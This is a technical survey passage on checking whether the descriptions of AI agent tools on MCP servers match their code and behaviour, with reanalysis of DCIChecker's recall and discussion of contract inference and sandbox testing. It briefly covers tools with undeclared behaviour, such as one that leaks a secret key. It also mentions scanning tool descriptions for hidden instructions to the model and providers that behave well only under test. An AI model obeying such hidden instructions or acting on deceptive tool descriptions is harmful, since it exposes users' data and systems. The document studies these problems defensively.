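1. Find the tools in a server's Python code and extract their names, schemas and descriptions.
2. Collect the code that each tool can reach. This includes its main function and the project's own functions that it calls, directly or indirectly, to a depth of three. Add a list of sensitive operations, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of stored credentials.
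3. Give a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the description and the code, and ask whether they agree.
4. In a separate prompt, ask whether they disagree. Both prompts also ask for the type of any inconsistency and for reasons.
5. If the two answers match, including the type, accept them. Otherwise, a third prompt shows the model both sets of reasons and asks for a final decision.

The depth limit seems to lose little. In a check of call depth, about 85% of the tools needed no more than two levels, and only 4.7% of the remaining calls at the third level led to more of the project's own code.

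DCIChecker asks two opposite questions because language models tend to go along with a question's framing. The effect was large on 400 real tools that people had labelled:

| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Do they agree?" only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Do they disagree?" only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The first prompt missed more than half of the inconsistencies. The second found them all, but about one in five of its reports were false positives. Arbitration was needed for 153 of the 400 tools. The full method missed five inconsistencies, all because arbitration overturned a correct result from the second prompt.

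### How many tools it flagged

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description at all. One likely reason is that the Python toolkit for MCP can take a tool's description from the explanatory text at the top of its function, so the description is empty if the developer leaves that text out.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had descriptions, or 11.2%. The paper's headline figure is 9.93% because it divides by all 19,200 tools, including those without descriptions. DCIChecker flagged at least one tool on 775 servers (35.0%), but 60% of the flagged tools were on 183 servers that each had three or more. An agent's risk therefore depends heavily on which servers it uses.

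Overclaimed functionality was the most common type of mismatch, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, which is about 470 tools, or 2.8% of those audited. More tools probably have undeclared side effects, because the count includes each tool only under its main type of mismatch.

### Testing the recall figure

The 97.5% recall comes from a sample that doesn't resemble the full set of tools. Shi and colleagues drew 200 tools at random from those that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 from the rest. Two researchers checked all 400, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 misses among the others, so recall within the sample is 192 / (192 + 5), or 97.5%.

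But in the full set, unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. Each flagged tool in the sample represents about 10 tools, and each unflagged one represents about 76. The five misses should therefore count for much more:

| Group | All tools | Labelled | Inconsistent in the sample | Estimate for all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,907 | 200 | 192 (96.0%) | 1,831 |
| Not flagged | 15,123 | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 378 |
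| Total | 17,030 | 400 | 197 | 2,209 |

```
recall      =  1,831 / 2,209   =  83%
prevalence  =  2,209 / 17,030  =  13%
```

Precision stays at 96%, because it depends only on the flagged tools.

Five misses are too few for an exact estimate. One more would have lowered the recall to 80%. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small sample, puts the miss rate between 1.1% and 5.7%:

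| Miss rate among unflagged tools | Missed tools | Recall | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 162 | 92% | 11.7% |
| 2.5% | 378 | 83% | 13.0% |
| 5.7% | 865 | 68% | 15.8% |

The published 97.5% is outside this range. Uncertainty about the false alarms matters much less, changing recall by less than one percentage point. The labels could also be wrong, since the paper doesn't mention hiding DCIChecker's verdicts from the people who checked them.

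*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a security census of MCP servers, reports this kind of result more cautiously. Kraishan inspected 120 files that a scanner hadn't flagged and found real problems in two. The paper reports a miss rate of 1.7%, with an interval of 0.5% to 5.9%, and doesn't convert it into a recall for the whole registry.

The same reweighting lowers the estimated precision of the "Do they disagree?" prompt from 79% to below 40%. The prompt raised 53 false alarms in the sample, at least 45 of them in the unflagged group, because the flagged group contained only eight consistent tools. Across all the tools, that would mean roughly 3,500 to 4,000 false alarms, compared with about 2,200 real inconsistencies. Arbitration therefore helps even more than the published comparison suggests.

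### Effects that the code check misses

An MCP tool for deletePlayer would probably be a short function that sends a DELETE request to the tournament API. DCIChecker would compare this function with the description "Deletes a player" and pass it because the two match. It would miss the removal of the enrolments, because the code that does this is on another server. DCIChecker may miss many such effects, since nearly half of the sensitive operations it found (3,606 of 7,562) were network operations.

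*SkillConsist* (2026) checks agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. It has a third verdict, "unknown", for when the evidence is incomplete. That would be the right verdict for deletePlayer, but DCIChecker can only return consistent or inconsistent.

DCIChecker might miss the cascade even with all the code. The paper's definition of this type of inconsistency covers any undisclosed change to persistent state, but the prompts limit it to permanent changes by tools whose descriptions imply that they only read. "Deletes a player" doesn't imply that. The model could still report the lost enrolments as undeclared functionality, and it didn't always follow the narrower definition. For instance, it flagged a tool that saved code to a file, as described, but also changed the file's permissions. However, the arbitration prompt tells the model to consider whether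 an alleged inconsistency is only a "trivial nitpick", and a model might treat the loss of enrolments as an obvious part of deleting a player.

A description can also agree with the code and still be incomplete. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions preparing local files but not which folders it may use. A contract based on that description would lack an important precondition.

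For these reasons, 13% is probably too low an estimate of how often a description misstates or omits something a call does. Not every case is serious. One flagged tool only saved an intermediate file while extracting text from a document.

### Project documents compared with code

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, had earlier reached a similar figure by a different method. Their program, MCPDiff, has a language model list the features in a server's code and those in its README and manifest files, which describe the project as a whole. It then compares the meanings of the two lists and calculates how far they match. The results for 10,240 servers were:

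| Match between documents and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Under 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The last two rows add up to 13.6%, which is close to 13% only by coincidence, because MCPDiff counts servers and DCIChecker counts tools. MCPDiff also ignores overclaiming, the most common type in DCIChecker's results, because Li and colleagues were looking for hidden behaviour.

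The documents differ too. In one example, a financial server's documentation left out the functions for submitting and cancelling orders. This could mislead a person choosing a server, but it would hardly mislead an agent that sees a tool named `submit_order`.

A low match may also partly reflect a project's size. Full matches were rarer among more popular projects, falling from 53.5% of servers with fewer than 10 GitHub stars to 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999, perhaps because popular projects have more features to document. But very poor matches were most common among the least popular servers.

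Li and colleagues report no hand-checked sample, so MCPDiff's accuracy is hard to judge. Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from the paper and tested it on their labelled tools, where it found 90 of the 197 inconsistencies and DCIChecker found 192. That test favours DCIChecker, because all but five of the known inconsistencies came from the group DCIChecker had flagged. The gap was about as wide on 280 artificial inconsistencies, of which MCPDiff found 112 and DCIChecker found 263, but these were modelled on DCIChecker's own seven types of inconsistency. MCPDiff caught 38 of the 40 artificial data leaks but only 3 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions.

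### Finding faulty documentation by running tools

Both programs need source code. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for faulty documentation by having an agent use the tool. It searches for user requests that make the tool fail with an error, and for requests that lead the agent to a wrong answer.

Wrong answers are harder to detect because ToolFuzz has no reference answer. It therefore writes several versions of the same request using synonyms, such as "libraries", "public libraries" and "city libraries". If the documentation is clear, the agent should make the same call and give the same answer each time. ToolFuzz reports a fault only if the calls differ, the answers differ, and a language model rates the answers as too different from the answer it predicted.

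One fault was in the documentation for a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When a user wanted cancer papers from 2020, the agent put "2020" among the search words and got a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates, which the documentation didn't mention. After the researchers added the syntax to the documentation, the agent searched correctly.

ToolFuzz flagged the answers to 1,156 of 2,521 requests as wrong. Milev and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed 622, so 46% were false alarms. They also tested a simpler method, in which one language model wrote requests from the documentation and another judged the answers. It found 11 real faults in 7,308 requests, and 92% of its alarms were false.

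ToolFuzz counts requests, and one missing sentence can cause hundreds of failures, so these results don't show how common faulty documentation is. The faults do matter, though, because rewriting the documentation of a set of file tools with the failed requests as examples raised an agent's success rate from 22% to 33%. Most of that gain didn't depend on ToolFuzz, since the agent's success rate reached 30% when a language model rewrote the documentation without the examples.

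ToolFuzz would also miss the deletePlayer cascade, because it compares only calls and answers, and neither would reveal the lost enrolments.

### Stale, aspirational and deceptive descriptions

A description can be false because the code has changed since someone wrote it, because the developer described a feature that doesn't exist yet, or because the provider wants to mislead. DCIChecker compares one version of the text with one version of the code, so it can't tell these causes apart. A project's history can help, since an outdated description should match an earlier version of the code.

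Most published measurements of staleness are indirect. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that about 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. These descriptions summarize a whole server in at most 100 characters. A low rate of change could mean that the servers stayed the same or that nobody updated the text.

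Kraishan found much more change among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 40.6% had changed the meaning or destination of an entry while keeping its identifiers, usually by rewriting the description. The two figures differ partly because Kraishan counted changes over periods of up to eleven months and left out servers with a single version. The registry stores no tool definitions, so neither study could detect changes to the tools themselves.

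*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on behaviour. It sent test requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools changed their responses while their version numbers stayed the same. A new response may still match the tool's description, but it can invalidate a contract inferred from older traces, even one tied to a version number.

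Much of the overclaiming plausibly occurs because developers describe what they want a tool to do rather than what it does. One tool submits orders to a trading exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order first, but the code submits orders without asking. A contract based on this description would include a safeguard that doesn't exist, which could be more dangerous than having no contract.

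Most overclaims probably do less harm than undeclared side effects, because the agent can notice that a promised feature is missing. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) examined how agents respond to inconsistent documentation in skills. DeepSeek recovered and completed the task in 56% of the affected runs, and failed by following the documentation in 12%. Haiku recovered in 27% and failed this way in 30%. Overpromised features caused 41 of the 97 failures of this kind across all the models. An undeclared side effect gives the agent less chance to recover, since the call succeeds and nothing in the response looks wrong.

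Deception is the hardest cause to identify. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was supposed to repeat a message but also returned a secret key from the server's settings. This could be leftover test code or an attempt to steal credentials, and the description would be the same either way.

Kraishan searched 14,353 servers for tool descriptions containing hidden instructions to the model and found none. This is reassuring about the crudest attacks, but the scanner looked for known patterns and wouldn't detect an ordinary false statement. It also recovered tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories.

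Checks are less reliable when a provider is deliberately misleading. Testing doesn't change an honest mistake, so results from a random sample of tools are a fair guide to the rest. But a dishonest provider can make a tool behave well during tests and change it afterwards, which is another reason to sandbox tools from untrusted providers.

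## Checking and repairing inferred specifications before use

Even when a method infers most clauses correctly, most of its contracts can contain an error. SATORI's precision, for example, was 81.2%. If each clause is correct with that probability and errors are independent, a five-clause contract has about a 35% chance (0.812⁵) of being entirely correct, and a ten-clause contract about 12%. For a five-clause contract to have a 95% chance, each clause must be correct with a probability of about 99%.

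Real errors aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can make several clauses wrong. RBCTest's misreading of GitLab's option "None" led to 13 further incorrect tests. The more the errors cluster in a few contracts, the more contracts are entirely correct. At one extreme, every contract is either entirely correct or entirely wrong, and 81% are entirely correct. At the other, no contract has more than one error, so 94% of five-clause contracts contain an error and only 6% are entirely correct. A precision of 81% is compatible with any share of correct contracts from 6% to 81%, so finding the real share requires scoring whole contracts.

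### Houdini's pruning loop

If the source code is available, a verifier can remove false clauses automatically. Houdini, which Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, describe, does this with the verifier that later checked Daikon's output. ESC/Java analyses one procedure at a time. When that procedure calls another, ESC/Java relies on the other's contract and doesn't look at its code, so every procedure needs a contract. Houdini guesses them:

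1. Generate a large number of candidate clauses from templates and attach them to the code.
2. Assume that all of them are true, and run the verifier on each procedure.
3. Delete every candidate that the verifier refutes.
4. Repeat until it refutes none.

Suppose the server runs this code:

```
deletePlayer(pid):
    old = players[pid]
    clearEntries(pid)
    remove players[pid]
    return old

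clearEntries(pid):
    remove every enrolment e with e.pid = pid
```

| Procedure | Candidate postcondition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clearEntries | players don't change | holds | holds | holds |
| clearEntries | enrolments don't change | refuted | | |
| deletePlayer | the player is gone | holds | holds | holds |
| deletePlayer | no other player changes | holds | holds | holds |
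| deletePlayer | enrolments don't change | holds | refuted | |

The false clause about deletePlayer survives the first round because the verifier assumes the clause about clearEntries, which is also false. Once the clearEntries clause is gone, the verifier refutes the deletePlayer clause in the second round. The loop always ends because every round except the last deletes at least one candidate.

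Houdini has now removed the clause that seemed true from five traces of players without enrolments. It hasn't replaced it, because no template produced the clause "the player's enrolments are gone". The remaining clauses are sound, but a faulty deletePlayer that kept the enrolments would satisfy all of them.

Published examples have the same weakness. *SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discusses a method that looks for two numbers in a list with a given sum and returns their positions. Houdini's postconditions for this method require only that the list exists and that each returned position is at least 0, so many incorrect programs would also satisfy them.

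Houdini can also remove true clauses, since a verifier may fail to prove them. *ExplainHoudini* therefore explains why Houdini removed each candidate, in terms of the other candidates. In the example above, the explanation for deletePlayer would point to clearEntries, where a reader would find the cascade.

### Feedback loops with language models

SpecGen starts from a language model's draft instead of templates. GPT-3.5 writes a contract for a Java program, a verifier checks it, and the model revises it using one error message, for up to ten rounds. If the contract still fails, SpecGen changes its operators without calling the model. It can swap "for all" with "there exists", "and" with "or", `<` with `<=`, or plus with minus. It tries the variants with the fewest and mildest changes first, and replaces any that the verifier rejects until the rest pass.

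| Method | Programs with a verified contract, of 385 |
|---|---|
| Daikon | 72 |
| Houdini | 98 |
| GPT-3.5, one draft per attempt | 164 |
| GPT-3.5 with verifier feedback | 218 |
| AutoSpec, a rival system | 247 |
| SpecGen | 279 |

The language-model methods had ten attempts per program, and a single attempt by SpecGen was much less reliable. Ma and colleagues report an average success rate of 60%, but weighting their figures for each type of program gives 49%. Each attempt took 15.5 verifier calls on average, about twice as many as using feedback alone.

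Changes to comparisons, such as `<` to `<=`, mattered most. Without them, SpecGen succeeded on only 223 programs, hardly more than with feedback alone. So the model's drafts were often correct except at the boundary. But one of the permitted changes turns "equals" into "does not equal", which can make a false clause true but nearly useless. If a draft falsely states that deletePlayer reduces the number of tournaments by one, the repaired clause would state only that it does not reduce the number by exactly one. Fifteen doctoral students rated the quality of the contracts, but Prasetya and colleagues point out that the study didn't measure how complete the contracts were.

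Tests can replace the verifier as the source of feedback. *ClassInvGen* (2025) has a model write tests together with its invariants and discards the invariants that fail, which raised the share of correct ones from 77% to 100%. This filter does not catch invariants that are correct but weak. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by telling the model whether its draft passes the tests and whether it rejects a set of wrong programs. At each turn the model may try out an assertion or submit an answer. The model decides when to stop, and the system keeps the best submission.

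Le and colleagues tested it on the short Python problems from the nl2postcond study, using that study's measures of correctness and completeness. All the methods used Llama 4 Scout and could see the code:

| Method | Correct | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 73.3% | 36.0% |
| Up to 12 independent attempts | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| Up to 12 attempts with feedback, all of them submissions | 98.7% | 85.8% |
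| Up to 12 turns of exploring and submitting | 99.4% | 89.6% |

Exploring helped the model abandon a flawed kind of postcondition. One function returns −1 if no number in a list meets a condition. When the model could only make submissions, it kept writing postconditions that began "the result is −1, or", which a program that always returns −1 would satisfy. When it could explore, it dropped that form on the fifth turn. A contract for deletePlayer that began "the response is 404, or" could have the same loophole.

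Even with the extra turns, SpecMind used only about 8,300 tokens per function, which cost a quarter of a cent. In the 23 hardest cases, Le and colleagues also showed the model a wrong program that its draft had accepted and allowed four more turns. The average share of wrong programs rejected then rose from 56% to 85%.

These scores overstate SpecMind's performance, because the loop stops when a draft does well on the same measure used to grade it. Its advantage was much smaller on 384 bugs from programming competitions. With ten attempts, SpecMind's postconditions distinguished 39.6% of the buggy programs from correct ones, compared with 27.9% for independent attempts.

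A loop can also improve the model itself. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, used one to build training data for SpecCoder. A teacher model inserted assertions at points inside working programs. The researchers kept an annotated program only if every assertion held in all the tests and each one that could be tested on mutants rejected at least 90% of them. They then trained smaller models on the results:

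| Model | Assertions correct, before → after | Mutants rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 28% → 44% | 17% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 52% → 65% | 20% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 63% → 81% | 26% → 68% |

The trained model needs no feedback to write assertions, so each draft takes no more compute than before. But training improved the assertions' strength much more than their correctness. About one in five of the best model's assertions was still wrong, so its output needs to be checked.

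### Computing clauses from code

Weakest-precondition analysis can calculate part of a function's contract without guessing. It starts at the end of the function and works backwards, replacing each variable with the expression the code assigned to it. For `p = p + 1` followed by `p = p * 2`, it derives a final value of (old p + 1) × 2. Each operation that can fail adds a condition under which the function stops with an error.

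*Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference* (Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap, 2026) combines this analysis with a language-model agent for Move, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. In one example, a function moves an amount between two accounts. The analysis derives that the call fails if either account is missing, if the sender has too little, or if the recipient's balance would exceed the largest number the balance field can hold. It also derives that only the two balances may change (a frame condition), and that the balance stays the same if the sender and recipient are the same account, a case that a person could easily forget.

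The analysis is weakest on loops because it needs a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through the loop. The agent proposes an invariant, the analysis derives the rest of the contract, and the prover checks it. A separate program also rejects some shortcuts, such as switching off verification or inventing a precondition.

The experiment used 26 functions, nearly all from real code that had no contracts, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. There were six mutants for each function, and the agents never saw them. Each tactic had 104 runs with each of two models, Sol 5.6 and the cheaper Terra 5.6:

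| Tactic | Rejects all six mutants, Sol | Rejects all six mutants, Terra | Cost relative to agent alone, Sol | Cost relative to agent alone, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 103 | 97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Analysis first, in a fixed order | 98 | 97 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Analysis when the agent wants it | 98 | 98 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The agents did very well even without the analysis. Adding it cut costs by 40% to 64% for functions that needed no loop invariant but raised them by 9% to 22% for functions that needed one, so the overall saving is uncertain. At list prices, a run by Sol alone cost between $0.21 and $1.41, depending on how much input was cached.

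All 624 contracts passed the prover, but 25 accepted at least one mutant and eight others got no verdict in time. Eleven of the 25 were for two list-search functions that can exit early. Only the agents with the analysis failed on these functions. They accepted the derived contract as soon as it verified, although it was too weak to catch an error on the early exit. The successful proof seems to have encouraged them to stop too soon.

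This experiment is closer to deletePlayer than the tests on short Python functions are, because some of the Move functions change stored records. But stored records are part of the Move language, so the prover can analyze them, whereas a web API's records usually sit in a separate database.

Similar calculations work for ordinary libraries. In *Inferring Concise Specifications of APIs*, Singleton, Leavens and colleagues (2019) worked forwards through the code of more than 2,300 Java methods. Their tool produced contracts for 75.7% of the methods, and a verifier confirmed all of these contracts. Each contract states either that the method changes nothing or which memory it may change.

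### What a passed check establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | How a bad contract for deletePlayer could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof against the code | the clauses hold in every run, as far as the verifier models the system | a database rule outside the verifier's view removes the enrolments |
| Passing tests | the clauses held in those runs | no test deletes a player with enrolments |
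| Rejecting mutants | the contract notices those particular errors | a false clause such as "no other record changes" also rejects mutants |
| Agreement between sources | the sources don't contradict each other | the documentation and the traces both omit the enrolments |

Proofs and tests remove false clauses, and mutants expose weak ones, so a contract should pass at least one check of each kind. Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they can fail in different ways, as documents and executions can, whereas two drafts by the same model may share a misunderstanding.

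A contract can pass all four checks and still not match what the designer wanted. Suppose again that finished tournaments were supposed to keep their enrolments, and the programmer forgot. The clause "all the player's enrolments are gone" follows from the code, holds in every test and rejects a mutant that keeps the enrolments. It is also consistent with a vague description such as "Deletes a player and related data", and DCIChecker would find no conflict between that description and the code. Someone who knows what the designer intended has to read the clause to catch the mistake.

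### How well people judge clauses

People are unreliable at judging whether inferred invariants are correct. For *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues gave 30 students in South Korea one of three small Java classes, with invariants that Daikon had inferred from 1,000 random tests. Between 65% and 83% of the invariants were correct. The students first spent 20 to 25 minutes writing their own invariants to learn the code. They then misjudged, on average, 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the group.

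The task was easier than judging intention, because the students could assume the code was right and only had to compare the invariants with it. Staats and colleagues checked whether program size or the students' grades or experience explained the results, and found that none did. The results contradict Nimmer and Ernst, who reported that people removed Daikon's errors easily, but the people in that earlier study had a verifier that showed them which invariants it could prove.

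Working programmers have the same difficulty with clauses written by language models. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. The participants recognised 74% of correct postconditions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. For a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates, one incorrect postcondition required duplicates from the first list to remain. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error.

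These rates imply that a single reviewer adds little. Suppose 81.2% of a contract's clauses are correct, and the reviewer keeps 74% of the correct clauses and 51% of the incorrect ones. Precision rises only from 81% to 86%, and the reviewer discards 26% of the correct clauses.

Explanations in plain English didn't help. Participants who saw comments that left out part of a postcondition were more confident than those who saw no comment, but they were right less often (54% of the time, compared with 63%). This is a reason to be wary of asking a model to explain its own contract.

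Concrete cases look more promising. When Kaufman and colleagues asked ten programmers to think aloud, those who judged a postcondition incorrect had usually worked through an example that violated it. A reviewer of deletePlayer might therefore do better with a question they can answer without reading code than with a formula: "Player 51 is in a finished tournament. After the deletion, should the result still list player 51?"

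Researchers who need reliable labels take further precautions. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019) used two annotators and dropped the invariants they couldn't resolve. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) had reviewers check 100 invariants against the source code, with Daikon's rewritten in Java so they couldn't tell which tool had produced each one. But reviewers who only mark the clauses on a list won't find the missing ones. To find those, they need to be asked a separate question, such as which other records refer to a player.

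### Tools without source code

A verifier needs a tool's code, so it cannot prove the contracts of most third-party tools. The caller can still test the contract in a sandbox, check it while using the tool, and test it again when the tool changes.

Sandbox tests are most useful when they are designed to prove a clause false. For each clause, the tester works out which starting state would make it false and creates that state, such as by enrolling the player first in the earlier probe of deletePlayer. A model can propose such states from the schema, and a wrong proposal does no harm in a sandbox.

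At run time, an agent can check clauses with observer calls:

```
before:  GET /players/42       the player exists
         GET /enrolments       save the whole list
call:    DELETE /players/42
after:   GET /players/42       expect 404
         GET /enrolments       expect only player 42's entries to be gone
```

This takes four extra requests, and other users' changes can cause false alarms. The larger limitation is that the last two requests detect damage only after it has happened. Reading the enrolments beforehand is more useful, because the agent can save them or decide not to go ahead. Some tools make it easier to avoid damage. Trofimov and Novikov mention dry runs, which show the caller a result without causing the effect, and holds, which are provisional changes that expire unless the caller confirms them. A dry run of deletePlayer that listed every record it would delete would reveal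 the cascade.

A contract also goes out of date. Staats and colleagues describe the usual remedy in testing, which is to check whether invariants from the old version of a program still hold in the new one. This finds clauses that have become false, but it can miss new effects. If an update makes deletePlayer send a farewell email, every old clause may still hold, so it is worth repeating the inference as well as the checks after an update. Version numbers don't reliably show when to do this, because a tool can change without getting a new one, as the ProbeID study found. A few scheduled sandbox tests would catch some of those changes.

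### Marking each clause as established, assumed or unknown

A contract with a doubtful clause is still useful if the agent knows which clause is doubtful. Nimmer and Ernst applied a simple version of this idea by separating proved invariants from unproved ones. For agent tools, Trofimov and Novikov argue that contracts should distinguish established, assumed and unknown properties, because acting on an assumption can cause a failure. For example, an agent that assumes it can undo a deletion may delete too freely.

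They don't specify what evidence each status requires. A workable rule for third-party tools is to call a clause established if it has passed sandbox tests designed to break it, run on the current version. A clause is assumed if its only support is documentation, convention, a provider's hint or a model's draft. It is unknown if there is no evidence or the evidence conflicts. If a clause fails at run time, the agent should stop relying on it until someone has tested it again.

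Suppose a tester deletes a player who is enrolled in a current tournament, compares the full lists of players and enrolments before and after, and also tries to delete a player who doesn't exist. The statuses could change like this:

| Clause for deletePlayer | From documents alone | After the sandbox tests |
|---|---|---|
| The player exists beforehand | assumed | established |
| The player is gone afterwards | assumed | established |
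| The call returns the old record | assumed | established |
| All other players are unchanged | assumed | established |
| Enrolments in current tournaments are gone | unknown | established |
| Enrolments in finished tournaments are gone | unknown | unknown |
| Nobody receives an email | unknown | unknown |

The tests covered only current tournaments, so the clause about enrolments was split in two. One more test, on a tournament that is not current, would settle the untested half. The clause about email will stay unknown until the tester can check an inbox.

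### The unequal costs of error

A clause in a contract needs more evidence when an error in it would do more harm. If the contract labels a destructive tool read-only, an agent may call it without asking and destroy something, whereas the opposite error only makes the agent ask an unnecessary question.

Let p be the probability that a call destroys something, L the cost of that loss, and c the cost of an unnecessary question. If asking always prevents the loss, the read-only label is the better choice only if

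```
p × L  <  (1 − p) × c,    or    p  <  c / (c + L)
```

If asking a question takes ten seconds and repairing the damage takes three hours, skipping the question saves time only if p, the chance of damage per call, is below 0.09%, or about one call in 1,100. Being 95% confident of this from tests alone would require about 3,200 varied calls with no damage, and few people will run that many. Read-only credentials are better because they prevent the damage even if the label is wrong.

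A provider's own read-only hint is too weak to meet this standard. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 39.9% of tools had the same four hints (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world). Excluding the largest publisher's tools, the share was 7.3%. This suggests that the publisher applied one template to its tools, and nobody has shown that the template is accurate for each of them.

People who are asked to approve harmless calls all day will probably stop reading the requests. Labelling every tool destructive would therefore be a mistake, and it makes sense to focus testing on the tools that agents call most often.

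For deletePlayer, nobody is likely to choose the read-only label. The costly mistake is in a single clause:

| Error in the contract | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It states that enrolments survive, but they don't | deletes the player without saving them | the enrolments are lost, perhaps with a tournament's results |
| It states that enrolments disappear, but they survive | saves a copy and asks first | one extra request and one unnecessary question |

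Fairly weak evidence, such as the `pid` in the enrolment schema, should therefore be enough to include a destructive effect in a cautious contract, but a clause stating that something survives should need much stronger evidence. Before deleting player 42, an agent with the contract above would list the player's enrolments. If there are none, it can go ahead once the user has confirmed the deletion. If they are all in current tournaments, it can tell the user exactly what will disappear. If one is in a finished tournament, it should save the record and tell the user that the result may be lost.
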